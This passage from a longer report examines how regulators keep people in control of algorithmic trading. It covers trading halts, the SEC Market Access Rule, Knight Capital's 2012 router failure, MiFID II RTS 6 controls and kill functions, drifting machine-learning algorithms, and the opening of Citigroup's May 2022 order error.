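The EU has no common price bands. MiFID II requires each regulated market, the legal term for a traditional exchange, to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves significantly within a short time. In exceptional cases, the exchange must also be able to cancel, vary or correct trades. Each exchange sets its own thresholds, taking into account how actively a security trades, and reports them to its national supervisor. A share can therefore stop trading on one venue while it continues on another, as happened in the United States in 2010.

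MiFID II leaves people to coordinate trading halts across venues. When the main venue for a security halts trading, it must notify its supervisor, and the national authorities can then decide whether other venues should stop too. They have little chance to do so in a very fast crash, such as the May 2022 fall in Nordic share prices, which was over within minutes.

A 2024 directive amending MiFID II strengthened these powers. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading in an emergency, even without a large price move, and must publish the principles behind their thresholds. If an exchange fails to act while trading becomes disorderly, the national supervisor can suspend trading. Member states had until 29 September 2025 to put the changes into national law, and some missed the deadline. The new powers therefore took effect at different times in different countries, although many of the same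 shares trade across borders.

### How much control a halt gives people

A halt mainly provides time, one of the five conditions of control, and the amount varies greatly. Nobody could have assessed the E-Mini market during its five-second halt. The buyers who returned at 2:45:33 were probably mostly computers, or people whose orders were already waiting. Five minutes is long enough for a trader to check a price feed and look for news, and 15 minutes is long enough to call a client or a risk manager.

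Halts do less to inform people. In 2010 traders could resume trading and were presumably competent to judge the risks, but they did not know whether the prices were real or which trades would stand. A reopening auction helps because the exchange publishes the price at which the waiting orders would match. Traders still need a separate way to switch off their firm's algorithm, since a halt does not change the firm's instructions.

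The people who set the thresholds have the most authority over US halts. The operating committee is made up of representatives from the exchanges and FINRA, and the SEC must approve its changes. Fund managers and brokers have no seat on it. A group of industry bodies asked the SEC to add them, arguing that this would make the committee better informed and less subject to conflicts of interest, but the SEC treated the request as outside the scope of its 2019 decision.

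The SEC can and does reject proposed changes to the LULD Plan. The exchanges proposed an amendment that would have moved nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, narrowing the bands for many of them. The SEC refused in an order published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). That decision determined when trading in those products would stop, without anyone at the SEC having to watch prices.

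People also have some discretion while the market is open, but often too little time to use it. If the best price on one side of the market is outside the band and the share is not in a limit state, the listing exchange may pause trading when the share is behaving abnormally. The LULD Operating Committee counted more than a million cases in 2025 that met the first two conditions, or about 4,150 a day. Most reflect only a wide gap between buying and selling prices, but nobody could examine each one.

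Discretion will matter more in overnight trading, which US exchanges plan to begin in December 2026. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out temporary price bands for 9 pm to 4 am. Software will take the official closing price and the last trade before 7:45 pm, then set a range from 20 percent below the lower price to 20 percent above the higher one. For a share that closed at $50 and last traded at $48, the range is $38.40 to $60. The SEC approved the plan after receiving no public comments.

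These bands stay fixed all night. If they prevent a share's price from adjusting to real news, the listing exchange can halt trading in it until the session ends. Someone at the exchange will have to tell real news from a mistaken order, with few overnight trades to judge by.

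## Limits set in advance, the chief executive's signature, and Knight Capital

The Market Access Rule takes effect earlier than a trading halt and applies to one firm at a time. It requires a broker's software to check each order before it reaches an exchange, and the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the checks comply with the rule. Knight Capital's chief executive signed this certification in March 2012, less than five months before the firm's software ran out of control.

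### What the rule requires

The rule applies to brokers whether they trade for clients or with their own money, and the SEC expected it to cover about 1,375 firms. Paragraph (b) requires each firm to maintain and document controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The SEC set no figures for these controls because it reasoned that a broker for small investors needs different settings from one that serves high-frequency traders.

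Paragraph (c) requires the broker to set a credit threshold for each client and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its software must reject any order that would exceed them. In the SEC's example, a client has a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but may not raise the limit at one exchange on the grounds that the client has not used its limit at another. One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades towards the threshold. The SEC required them to count orders as they send them, because exposure can build up very quickly, but let them discount orders that are unlikely to trade.

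The software must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, or that appear to duplicate earlier orders. If someone types an order for 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000, a comparison with the quoted price will catch it. The broker must look for errors "over a short period of time" as well as order by order, because an algorithm may split a large order into smaller ones that each look normal. Other controls enforce legal requirements, for instance by blocking orders during a trading halt. Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately.

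Paragraph (d) requires all these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had simply relied on their clients' assurances, and the SEC objected that such clients were in effect policing themselves. Now only the broker's staff may adjust the settings, and they must be able to monitor the controls in real time. A broker may buy the software from a supplier that is independent of the client. It may also assign some of the legal checks to another broker that knows the client better, but it remains responsible for them.

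Paragraph (e) requires a review of the controls at least once a year, after which the chief executive must sign a certificate. Several commenters complained about the burden, and some wanted a chief risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC kept the chief executive as the signatory to make the most senior manager responsible, and it hoped the certificate would get business and compliance staff to talk to each other. It estimated that the task would take the chief executive five hours a year.

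Software rejects any order that exceeds a limit, without anyone having to notice or agree. Human authority rests with the people who chose the limit, who had time to think about it. The signed certificate makes the chief executive answerable for the whole system but doesn't block any orders. It helps only if being answerable leads the chief executive to find out whether the limits are any good. Chief executives can order changes, but they depend on their staff for information, so they can sign a correctly worded certificate for limits that would never block anything.

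### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2011 and 2012 Knight accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was SMARS, a router that turned parent orders into child orders. In its order against the firm, the SEC explained how the router failed.

In July 2012 Knight changed the router's software so that its clients could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg.

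When Knight still used Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely.

From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completions but did not pass them on to the router.

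The faulty code processed 212 parent orders and produced more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. That is nearly 19,000 executions per parent order, compared with about 130 child orders per parent order in Beason and Wahal's data.

| | Total in about 45 minutes | Average per minute | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
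| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

The positions were about $3.5 billion of shares that Knight had bought and $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and helped move the price by more than 5 percent, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

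Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router, and this error arose inside it. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault. Knight also limited order prices to within 9.5 percent of the best quote. That limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction, including the 212 parent orders.

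### What Knight's staff could see and do

The first warning came at about 8:01 am, when an internal system began to e-mail a group of employees about the router with the message "Power Peg disabled". Some clients had sent orders for early trading, and these ran into the same installation error. The system had sent 97 such e-mails by 9:30, when the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The period before the market opened was the only time anyone could have investigated without the firm losing money every second.

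After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account where Knight put trades that its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the position would have passed in less than a second at the average rate in the table. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders.

The staff were watching a screen called PMON, which displayed positions only after the trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not show the limits, so the staff had to know them already. In heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The account also held trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell quickly where the new ones came from.

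Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so it began to process new parent orders there as well.

Knight's technology staff probably had the physical means to stop the trading, but no instruction to use it. In its order, the SEC mentions no technical obstacle to disconnecting the router, and it faults Knight for giving the staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a failing system. They could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault, whereas repairing the system required an accurate diagnosis within minutes. But disconnecting it would also have cut off clients' orders, and an engineer may hesitate to do that on their own authority.

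Knight knew how to automate such a decision, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically once their losses passed a limit. EU rules later required trading firms to have kill functionality.

### How Knight found itself compliant

Knight's compliance department began assessing the firm's controls with business and technology staff before the rule took effect in July 2011. They concluded that Knight complied with it, but they had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

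The written description of the controls was unfinished for a year. A draft from September 2011 left out the Electronic Trading Group, a large source of the firm's orders. A revised draft in January 2012 still omitted the desk that acted as lead market maker, and Knight added that desk to the description only in July. Later reviewers had to spend much of their time filling gaps in the document before they could evaluate the controls. They also disagreed about whether certain procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed.

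Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because its lead market making desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after trading began on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

The certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 said Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule required a statement that the controls and procedures did comply. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, although it accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

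The error probably made no difference to what happened in August. A correctly worded certificate would have been false, but the chief executive believed that Knight complied and would presumably have signed it anyway. Eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for the chief executive also believed this. All these signatures were based on reviews that had never covered a failure of the router. The chief executive could have ordered better controls but lacked the information that would have shown they were needed.

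The SEC's order was against the company alone. The $12 million penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so it can have added little to Knight's financial incentive to avoid such an accident. The SEC also required Knight to hire an independent consultant, whose review had to cover the installation of new code, the response to incidents and the automatic link between capital thresholds and orders.

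### Merrill Lynch and limits that blocked nothing

Merrill Lynch had software that rejected orders above a set size. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) attributes at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 to limits that the firm had set too high to be effective. For one stock, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, 63 times the roughly 79,000 shares that traded on a typical day.

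Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the thresholds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. For most institutional share orders, they set hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, at a maximum value of $250 million and a maximum size of between 5 million and 25 million shares. A trading business has a reason to prefer a high limit, since a low one may stop a client's genuine order. The Market Access Rule gives the broker exclusive control over the limits but does not specify which of its departments should set them.

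In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm for a client's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company, and the price fell by more than 99 percent in less than two seconds. The order was less than a tenth of the lowest share limit in that range. In September 2012 a trader had sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, when the client wanted it spread over the day, and the price rose 4 percent in under two seconds. Merrill periodically reviewed its controls and confirmed that they functioned as expected, but did not consider whether limits this high could be effective.

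Merrill responded that exchanges had cancelled most of the erroneous trades and that it was "not aware of any client who was harmed", according to Fox Business' *Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes*. Merrill's response does not address traders at other firms, who may have bought or sold something else based on a trade that an exchange then cancelled.

Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the SEC's highest penalty under the rule. Goldman Sachs had paid $7 million, Latour Trading $5 million, Morgan Stanley $4 million and Wedbush $2.44 million. The SEC also found that Merrill had violated the certification requirement in 2013 and 2014. Cadwalader's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (2016), a law firm's summary, adds that Merrill had failed to establish the required controls for fixed-income securities such as bonds.

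### More recent cases

Regulators still find limits that are too high. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, one broker's volume limit blocked only orders that exceeded 500 percent of a share's average daily trading volume. The broker later lowered the limit to 30 percent. For shares priced above $50, it accepted prices up to 5 percent away from the market, while the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3 percent, so its software could pass an order at a price the exchange would treat as an obvious mistake.

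Another firm had no records of why it had chosen its thresholds. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls*, FINRA concluded that some appeared too high to serve their purpose. Without recorded reasons, an annual reviewer can confirm that a limit exists but can hardly tell whether it is sensible. The problem is common enough to appear in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which lists unreasonable pre-trade limits and undocumented reasons for them among its findings, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

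Faulty algorithms also still get past brokers' checks. On 23 October 2019, three algorithms at GTS Securities generated 635 erroneous orders, all of which reached the market, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders*.

Some firms neglected the annual review itself. FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations* reported that SogoTrade, an online broker, paid a $75,000 fine for failing to carry out the required reviews from January 2018 to December 2024 and for lacking adequate controls. In 2010 the SEC estimated that legal and compliance work under the rule would cost the average broker about $35,000 a year. Seven years of that work would cost more than three times the fine, although a small broker may well spend less.

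After paying the SEC's $4 million penalty, Morgan Stanley agreed to pay FINRA $1 million. According to FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley to pay $1M fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules*, the firm's reviews of some controls were inadequate from August 2019 to June 2023. The firm required staff to examine each order its software had paused, but not to record why they released it, so a later reviewer would have had trouble telling careful decisions from automatic ones.

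### The CFTC's choice of principles for futures

The Market Access Rule covers securities, so it does not apply to futures such as the E-Mini. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for futures, called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. They would have required pre-trade controls at trading firms, at the brokers that clear their trades and at exchanges. They would also have required algorithms to be tested and some trading firms to register. The industry objected most strongly to a provision that would have let the CFTC inspect firms' source code without a subpoena. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020.

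The CFTC instead adopted three short principles that bind the exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must apply its own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and it must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Each exchange decides how to meet these requirements.

The SEC had considered a similar division of labour in 2010, when several commenters argued that exchanges were best placed to check orders and would treat every firm alike. It gave brokers the primary responsibility but let them use tools that exchanges provided. A broker's checks depend on the quality of its internal reviews, which failed at Knight. An exchange's checks avoid that problem but cover only the orders it receives. Knight's router was sending orders to several venues, so only Knight could have enforced a limit on its total exposure.

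### Whether Knight's breach excuses the rule

Defenders of the Market Access Rule can reply that Knight broke it, so the accident shows what happens without the required controls, not that the rule was empty. This is convincing as far as the limits are concerned. The rule required Knight to have a firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders, and Knight had none. If it had set one at $100 million, the unwanted positions would have reached that amount in about 40 seconds at the average rate. If the loss had been the same share of the positions as in the real accident, it would have been about $7 million.

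The reply is less convincing for the review and the certificate. These were the rule's means of revealing a missing limit, and at Knight they had produced a finding of compliance. The SEC held after the loss that the reviews had also broken the rule. Before the loss, the people who signed believed that Knight complied, and the phrase "reasonably designed" gave them no figure to check against. If every review that misses a serious fault counts as a breach, no accident can be evidence against the certification requirement. The requirement has to be judged by whether it leads executives to find and correct faults.

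Enforcement cases are a biased sample for that purpose. Regulators do not issue press releases about a chief executive who demands a lower limit before signing, or about an erroneous order that a broker's software rejects. The rule may have prevented many accidents that nobody outside the firms has heard of.

Still, Merrill's disruptions began after Knight's public failure, which gave any chief executive about to sign a certificate good reason to ask how high the firm's limits were. Some of Merrill's trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares per order. Merrill reduced those limits to 50,000 shares after the SEC began investigating.

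## What MiFID II requires of firms that trade by algorithm

The EU prescribes more of the methods for testing, monitoring and stopping trading software than the US Market Access Rule, which largely leaves them to the broker. Article 17 of MiFID II sets general duties for firms that trade by algorithm, and in RTS 6 the European Commission turned them into requirements for each stage of an algorithm's life, from the first test to an emergency shutdown. The Commission justified these requirements in a memorandum in its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), writing that trading technology had changed a great deal in ten years and that the risks of algorithmic trading can arise in any kind of electronic trading.

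The main requirements serve different conditions of control, and each leaves a supervisor something to check.

| Requirement in RTS 6 | Condition it mainly serves | What a supervisor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (Article 1) | Power | Who may approve and change each algorithm, and who solves problems |
| Compliance staff (Article 2) | Competence, information | Whether the staff can explain how the algorithms work |
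| Testing (Articles 5 to 7) | Information | Test results, and the log of changes with names |
| Annual self-assessment (Article 9) | Information | The validation report, the audit of it, and the repairs that followed |
| Stress tests (Article 10) | Information during heavy trading | The volumes tested, and whether the controls kept up |
| Kill functionality (Article 12) | Power | The written policy on its use, and a trial run |
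| Pre-trade controls (Article 15) | Power, used in advance | The limits, the reasons for them, and how often they blocked an order |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | Information, time | The times of events and alerts, and whether staff can be reached |

No article covers the fifth condition, effect, so a firm could meet all these requirements without evidence that a person had ever changed what an algorithm did.

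### Before an algorithm trades

Article 1 requires a firm to set out clear lines of accountability for approving algorithms and for fixing problems found through monitoring. Staff must be able to ask for instructions and carry them out quickly, which Knight Capital's engineers could not do in August 2012. The firm must also separate its trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

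MiFID II ties responsibility for trading algorithms to named people in two ways. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update before the firm uses it. For every material change to the software, the firm must also record what was changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. After an accident, a supervisor can therefore find out from the record who approved the code, but not whether that person understood it.

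The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys points out that UK senior managers can also be accountable for trading, risk, technology and compliance under a separate regime.

Article 2 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of algorithmic trading, which may be enough to ask a trader a good question but not always to judge the answer. Article 3 goes further, requiring anyone responsible for risk or compliance in algorithmic trading to have the skills to follow up on automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge traders when an algorithm disrupts the market or they suspect market abuse. The European Commission therefore required the same person to have both skill and authority, since either is of little use alone.

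Under Article 5, the firm must have a method for testing that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must test again after a substantial update. Article 6 adds conformance tests, which check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange, for instance that it reads the exchange's price data correctly. These duties do not cover an algorithm that only proposes investments for people to execute by hand.

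Article 7 requires the firm to run its behavioural tests away from the live system, so that a faulty algorithm cannot send real orders. But a separate test of the new code would not have revealed the mistake at Knight, where a technician missed a server in the live system. Article 11 requires a designated person to review each material change to the live system, but the review takes place before the change, and a missed server becomes visible only afterwards.

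Article 8 offers better protection against that kind of mistake. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must limit the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and the number of venues it may use. The Commission wanted cautious limits and closer monitoring than usual for new algorithms. If the limits are low and the software enforces them, they cap the damage from an error that nobody foresaw.

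### The annual self-assessment and the stress tests

The annual self-assessment covers the firm's algorithms, governance, emergency plans and overall compliance with Article 17. The risk management function writes the validation report, with help from staff who have the technical knowledge. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

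This resembles the annual review and certificate in the Market Access Rule, and has the same weakness because the firm examines itself. However, the report has to come from people outside the trading desk, and according to ESMA (2026) it should state whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6. Knight's reviewers overlooked a missing control, which is harder to do with a list of required controls, but a firm can still report that it complies with an article without checking whether the control would work.

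As part of the assessment, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If it handled 10 million messages on its busiest day, it must test with 20 million. The test covers the monitoring tools and pre-trade controls as well as the trading software, so it could reveal a monitoring screen that lags in heavy trading, as Knight's did.

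Testing at twice the recent peak volume may not be enough. During the Flash Crash of 2010, some firms faced almost ten times their usual volume. A firm whose busiest recent day was twice its normal level would have tested at only four times normal. ESMA accepts that simulating high message volumes is fairly simple, but that simulating the whole path of a trade, from the order to the processing after the trade, is harder. It asks for reasonable assurance on the harder simulation.

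### Who can use the kill function, and what it leaves open

In an emergency, the firm must be able to use its kill function to cancel unexecuted orders immediately on one venue or all, whether they came from individual traders, trading desks or clients. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the others in place.

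In its Q&A answer *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA explained that a firm with several trading systems may combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as a single decision by the firm can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders, or any part of them.

RTS 6 does not specify who decides when to use the kill function. The firm must write a policy on its use, and must review and test its emergency arrangements every year. Compliance staff must either have access to the function themselves or always be in contact with someone who does. The firm may also give access to traders, risk managers or a few engineers. A trader knows the algorithm best but may be reluctant to give up a profitable strategy or admit a mistake. A compliance officer has less to lose from stopping, but may be unable to tell an error from an unusual trade. If the policy reserves the decision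 for an executive, the people watching the screen must contact that executive before they can stop the algorithm, which keeps trading in the meantime.

Brokers and trading venues can also intervene. A broker that gives clients direct access to the market must be able to stop their orders. RTS 7, the equivalent standard for trading venues, requires them to have policies on suspending a member's access and on members' duty to operate their own kill functionality. It appears in the UK as the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017).

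After a firm cancels its orders, the algorithm can send new ones if it is still running, and the firm still holds positions from trades that have already happened. RTS 6 deals with both problems separately, in Article 14, which requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and for managing outstanding orders and positions.

If Knight had cancelled its orders and disconnected its router ten minutes after the market opened, it would already have had about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at that morning's average rate. Someone would have had to decide whether to close them at once, which would have moved prices against the firm, or keep them and risk a larger loss. Stopping early would probably have saved Knight most of its loss, but a kill switch could not have reversed the trades already made.

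Using the kill function can also do harm. A firm may have bought $50 million of shares and still have an unfilled order to sell futures as protection against a fall in the market. If it cancels all its orders, it is left holding the shares without that protection. The kill function may cancel clients' orders along with the faulty ones. The market can suffer too when large buyers and sellers withdraw, as in the Flash Crash.

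The European Commission therefore required firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA recommended gradual procedures where they limit that risk. Gradual shutdown is hard to combine with immediate cancellation. An algorithm that sends endless orders needs to stop at once, while a properly working algorithm at a large market maker should perhaps withdraw in steps. The person operating the kill switch has to decide which case it is, often within seconds and with incomplete information. A written policy that lists the signs of each case would help more than a faster switch.

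### Limits on orders and monitoring in real time

Article 15 requires pre-trade controls like those in the Market Access Rule, with automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. A firm may override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA recommends adding soft blocks, which warn the trader before an order reaches the hard limit.

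Article 15 also contains an execution throttle, which counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated employee turns it on again. This is unusual because most controls let the system continue unless somebody intervenes. The employee can take time to look for the cause, since no new orders go out in the meantime.

A throttle might have contained the Knight accident. If the router had shut down once any of its 212 parent orders reached 1,000 executions, it could have made at most about 212,000 executions instead of more than 4 million. But the firm sets the limit itself, as Merrill Lynch did with its order limits, and could set it far too high. A firm may also omit the throttle if its strategies do not run repeatedly in this way, provided it explains why in its self-assessment.

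ESMA has tried to make badly chosen limits easier to detect. It expects firms to record the reasons for their limits, using quantitative data, and to count how often each limit takes effect. If a limit has blocked nothing for two years, a supervisor can ask whether it is too high.

It also considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the effect of their orders on the market during the day and update their limits accordingly. This should make the limits more accurate, but staff who once chose a number would instead choose how software calculates it, and the result could surprise them on a bad day.

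The limits apply to each order, but Article 16 also requires people to monitor the algorithms as a whole whenever the firm is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must do this. According to ESMA, the head of a trading desk cannot serve as the risk control function because they are not independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department cannot because it lacks the powers to challenge them.

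The monitoring software must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. A computer can do a lot of trading in that time. Every five seconds, on average, Knight's router made more than 7,000 executions and added about $12 million to the firm's unwanted positions. Even so, an alert after five seconds would have been a great improvement for the people watching Knight's screen.

The deadline applies only to the alert. The human response must come "in a timely manner", and remedial action "as soon as possible". This is probably sensible, because a fixed deadline might push people to act before they understood the problem. But supervisors must therefore judge the human response case by case, although they can measure the software precisely. They can more simply test Article 16's requirement that they and the trading venues be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must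 also periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

### What supervisors found

Three reviews provide most of the public evidence on whether firms comply. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published one in February 2018, a month after RTS 6 took effect, which was too early to show how the standard worked in practice. It found that firms were taking steps to reduce the risks, but some needed to get better at documenting development and testing, considering the risk of market misconduct, and identifying which of their activities counted as algorithmic trading.

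ESMA and the national supervisors examined pre-trade controls in 2024 to follow up on the sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022. They found that most firms had made these controls part of their trading and risk management. But the way firms implemented and governed them often differed, and was "not always robust". ESMA's published account gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether a few firms had weak controls or a large minority did.

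The most detailed evidence comes from the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. The FCA read the firms' latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting evidence, asked for data, and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

The self-assessments had improved since 2018, and most firms understood the rules better. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many placed them on an internal server, so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor, and some reviewed past changes for material ones that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

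Most of the weaknesses were in the human part of the system. Some compliance teams knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders effectively, and some did not understand how the pre-trade and post-trade controls worked. In certain firms it was unclear who was responsible for those controls. Some lists of algorithms did not specify who was allowed to operate them. A few self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including the training of compliance staff, and some firms were slow to fix the problems they had found.

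Firms varied in how thoroughly they tested their algorithms. Some used data from the most turbulent periods they could find and added new periods as they occurred, while others tried only a narrow range of scenarios. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed them. RTS 6 permits a firm to use a supplier's testing environment, but the firm is still responsible for results that it may be unable to assess.

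The FCA's findings are encouraging about automatic limits but less so about people's ability to question the algorithms. They have two important gaps. The sample included no brokers that mainly execute clients' orders, as Merrill Lynch did in the SEC's cases. The published findings also don't mention kill functionality, so they don't show whether staff at these firms would stop an algorithm in time. The FCA gave feedback to firms that needed to improve and asked some for attestations, which are formal assurances that depend on what the firm knows about itself.

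### Algorithms that keep learning

RTS 6 assumes that an algorithm stays the same until somebody changes it. The firm tests it, a named person approves it, and the firm tests it again after the next substantial update. But a machine-learning system may adjust itself to new data every week, or even continuously. ESMA warned in its briefing that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that the firm has never tested.

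Suppose a firm retests an algorithm whenever an update changes its average order size by more than 10 percent. Each weekly recalibration increases the size by 2 percent, so no update requires a test. After a year, the average order is about 2.8 times as large as in the version the firm approved. Everyone followed the procedure, but nobody decided that the algorithm should place such large orders. If the firm instead compared each update with the last version it tested, it would have to retest the algorithm in the fifth week.

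ESMA interprets a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. The briefing lists retraining machine learning components among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider a new test, which leaves the firm some discretion. A firm that retrains every night cannot fully test each version and have a person approve it. It may have to approve a range of permitted behaviour instead and have software stop the algorithm when it leaves that range.

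ESMA bases its demand for explainable algorithms on Article 2, which requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of their firm's algorithms. They can hardly have that if nobody in the firm can explain the algorithm. The argument is convincing, but the standard is vague. A firm might be able to explain which data the model uses and what its designers wanted it to do, but not why it sold a particular share at 10:42. The general explanation may satisfy an annual review, but a person who has to decide whether to stop the algorithm needs something closer to an explanation of the trade itself, and needs it quickly. Firms seem far from being able to provide this, since the FCA found that some compliance staff struggled with their firms' existing algorithms.

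The machine-learning component may also be separate from the algorithm that sends the orders. According to ESMA, some firms use techniques such as reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often without human intervention. The conventional algorithm might pass every test while the signals it receives change completely. ESMA therefore wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their pre-trade controls. A limit on order size works even if nobody can explain the signal, but it will not catch a bad decision within the limit, such as selling the wrong share in a normal amount.

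### The state of the rules in 2026

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have amended RTS 6 in 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed financial reforms that would move the rules on authorising and operating trading venues from MiFID II into a regulation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025). ESMA would supervise the most important venues directly. The venue rules are separate from Article 17, which binds the firms that trade on those venues.

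The UK regulators' joint list of reforms planned for the next two years, the Financial Services Regulatory Initiatives Forum's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), includes no change to RTS 6 among its wholesale market measures. The FCA did propose moving parts of RTS 7 into its own rulebook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The deadline for comments was 16 October, according to the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026).

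The main development of the year was ESMA's non-binding briefing of 26 February. Firms can depart from it without explaining why. RTS 6, which the Commission adopted in 2016, does not mention AI. To act against a firm over an algorithm that has drifted, or that nobody can explain, a supervisor would have to show a breach of the regulation's articles on testing and compliance staff.

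## Warnings a trader can override, and Citigroup's error of May 2022

When an order exceeds one of a firm's limits, a hard block rejects it, while a soft block warns the trader, who can then cancel the order or send it anyway. A soft block leaves the decision to the trader, who may know that a client really does want to sell an unusually large holding. But the trader may also be mistaken or in a hurry, which is the reason for hard blocks.

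Firms often combine warnings, which a trader can override, with blocks, which stop an order outright. On one Citigroup trading desk in London, the software displayed a warning if an order for a single share was worth more than $50 million and refused the order if it was worth more than $2 billion. The trader decided whether to go ahead with orders between those amounts. On 2 May 2022 a trader on that desk overrode hundreds of warnings at once, and share prices across Europe fell within minutes.

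### How $58 million became $444 billion

Two UK regulators reconstructed the morning of the error in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

It was a public holiday in the UK, but most other European markets were open. Citigroup had received a request to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling a basket of European shares, starting with $58 million. A spreadsheet tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order management system.

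The system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

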